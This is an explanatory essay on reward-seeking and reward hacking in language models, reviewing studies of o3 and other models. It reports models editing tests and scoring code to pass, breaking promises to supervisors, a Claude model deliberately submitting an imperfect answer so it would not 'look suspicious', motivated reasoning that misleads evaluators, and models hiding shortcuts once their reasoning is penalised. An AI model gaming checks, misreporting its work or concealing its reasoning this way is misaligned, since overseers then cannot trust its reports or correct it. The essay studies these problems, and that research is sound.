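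A model can learn to inflate its grades without considering who rewards it or why. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the input revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. Reward-seeking usually can't be seen in a model's behavior, because graders mostly reward what users and developers want.

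Højmark and colleagues tested whether models favour the grader over users by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then used double quotation marks much more than the second, the model was favouring the grader. The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the model's instructions would not have worked as well, because a capable model may recognise this as a test.

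Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as between users and leadership, so the later ones had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

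Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
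|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version already broke most of its promises before it had learned anything from these documents, at a rate close to the 87%, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. It largely stopped breaking them when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report, gave a similar pattern.

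In all these tests the evaluator is the trainers' grader. The late version often followed the grader even against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership, so it looks like Turner's evaluation-child. But Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another reason, such as to avoid being modified, just as a student may care about every mark only because she wants to get into medical school.

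Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the tests. In short programming exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour on one point of style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points between the same two versions of Kimi K2.5.

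Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily gamed tasks differently from other tasks, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers worked against the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The trend may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result could mean either that a new model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents haven't worked, since they had needed extensive trial and error. But their own evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, so it is too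 early to conclude that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

### When training favours reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation of how a tendency can spread without anyone rewarding it. It uses the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

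Suppose that half of a model's answers involve some thought about what the grader will check, and that those answers succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. As a simplification, assume that each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their success. The share that consider the grader then rises from 50% to 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, after one round and to 86% after ten, although the grader rewards only success. In a small simulation, traits correlated with good answers spread even though the reward did not depend on them, traits correlated with bad answers became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes.

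Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring such pressures. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 exercises. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets practice in 1,000 of them if they are split equally among ten kinds, but in only ten if they are split equally among a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

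Trying to do what the user wants is also useful in nearly every training exercise, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would learn to seek reward instead. Reward-seeking scores higher only when the trainers' grader makes mistakes, so varied training should be most likely to produce it when many of the graders are easy to fool.

### What a model answers when asked

Many addicts object to what they keep doing, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports something that looks a little like this in o3. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked o3 to write a program to do a certain calculation very fast. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and stopped the software from measuring the time properly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten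 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what users wanted.

In METR's tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies at least 30% of runs. The model could see all of the scoring code in the second set, which may have made it easier to bypass. Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped, and it still planned to cheat in most attempts. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when told that the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, though it may have recognised the story as artificial. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. A few used an easier method that the models lacked and started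 their clocks late.

When o3 exploited METR's scoring software, a high score brought it no reward. According to METR, o3 had learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing it in similar settings. This is much like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for cheese it no longer wants.

Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, o3 did something that it could identify as wrong by some standard. But the addict also wants to resist his craving, and o3's answers don't show that it had any similar desire. METR asked about the user's intention, and o3 could know that the user would object without objecting itself, just as a burglar knows that the homeowner would object.

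Asking o3 what it wanted for itself would not settle the matter either. Models often say they would never cheat, but developers train them to be safe, and that training affects what they say about cheating as well as whether they do it. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward this. A model that cared only about its score would condemn cheating whenever it expected a grader to like that answer.

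A better test would resemble the Philippine smokers' deposits. Before a model starts a task, researchers could offer it the option of hiding the scoring code from itself. If it regularly accepted, and had no reason to expect credit for accepting, that would be better evidence of its own standard than its answers to any number of questions.

The problem has continued in newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model had put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In a case from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained access to answers it was not supposed to see, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It evidently knew what people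 would object to and used this knowledge to avoid being caught.

### Reasoning towards a fixed answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check that reasoning for something like human self-deception. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct one of five tendencies. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Each of the others learned to recommend the risky option, the safe option, the immediate reward or the delayed reward. They then gave each version a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior, and asked it to reason through them.

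As training went on, the models followed the principles less and their justifications became more strained. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society by making people angry, raising awareness and so helping to combat racism. Howe and Carroll had a more capable model rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the two researchers checked the ratings by scoring 50 examples by hand. The researcher's score matched the model's in 27 cases and was within one point in 46.

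Training determined which options each model preferred, much as chance determined whether people in Klein and Kunda's history quiz wanted a man to be clever. On the same set of questions, the model trained to prefer safe options argued for them when its principles favoured risk, and the model trained to prefer risky options argued for those when its principles favoured safety. Since both models faced the same kind of question, what training had rewarded explains the difference.

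Except with the harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model which answer it believed was correct before it worked through the principles. This is a weakness because it invites the model to defend a choice it has already made. When they dropped this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly.

The trainers designed the reward to encourage exactly these tendencies, so the models did not exploit it. Their reasoning did mislead an overseer's evaluator, since a small model checking for violations approved some answers that it had rejected without the reasoning. It is less clear whether the reasoning also misled the models themselves. The people Kunda studied needed a case they found convincing before they could reach the conclusion they wanted, whereas Llama may have been going to give the same answer anyway and written a justification only because it was instructed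 to. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with a sound argument for the other answer and seeing whether the model changes its answer.

### Penalising what a model admits

An obvious remedy for shortcuts is to penalise a model when its reasoning reveals one. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model, because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions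 of cheating stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

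The model exploited the trainers' evaluator by taking shortcuts and by leaving them out of the text that the penalty covered. This doesn't mean that it had deceived itself. A man who stops mentioning his drinking to his wife still knows that he drinks, and a model may keep track of things it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that the model was taking account of a grader, though neither its instructions nor its reasoning mentioned one.

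This kind of silence would also make METR's question less useful. The o3 model described its cheating openly, so METR knew what to ask about. A model trained under such a penalty might give no sign that it had cheated, so evaluators wouldn't know to ask.
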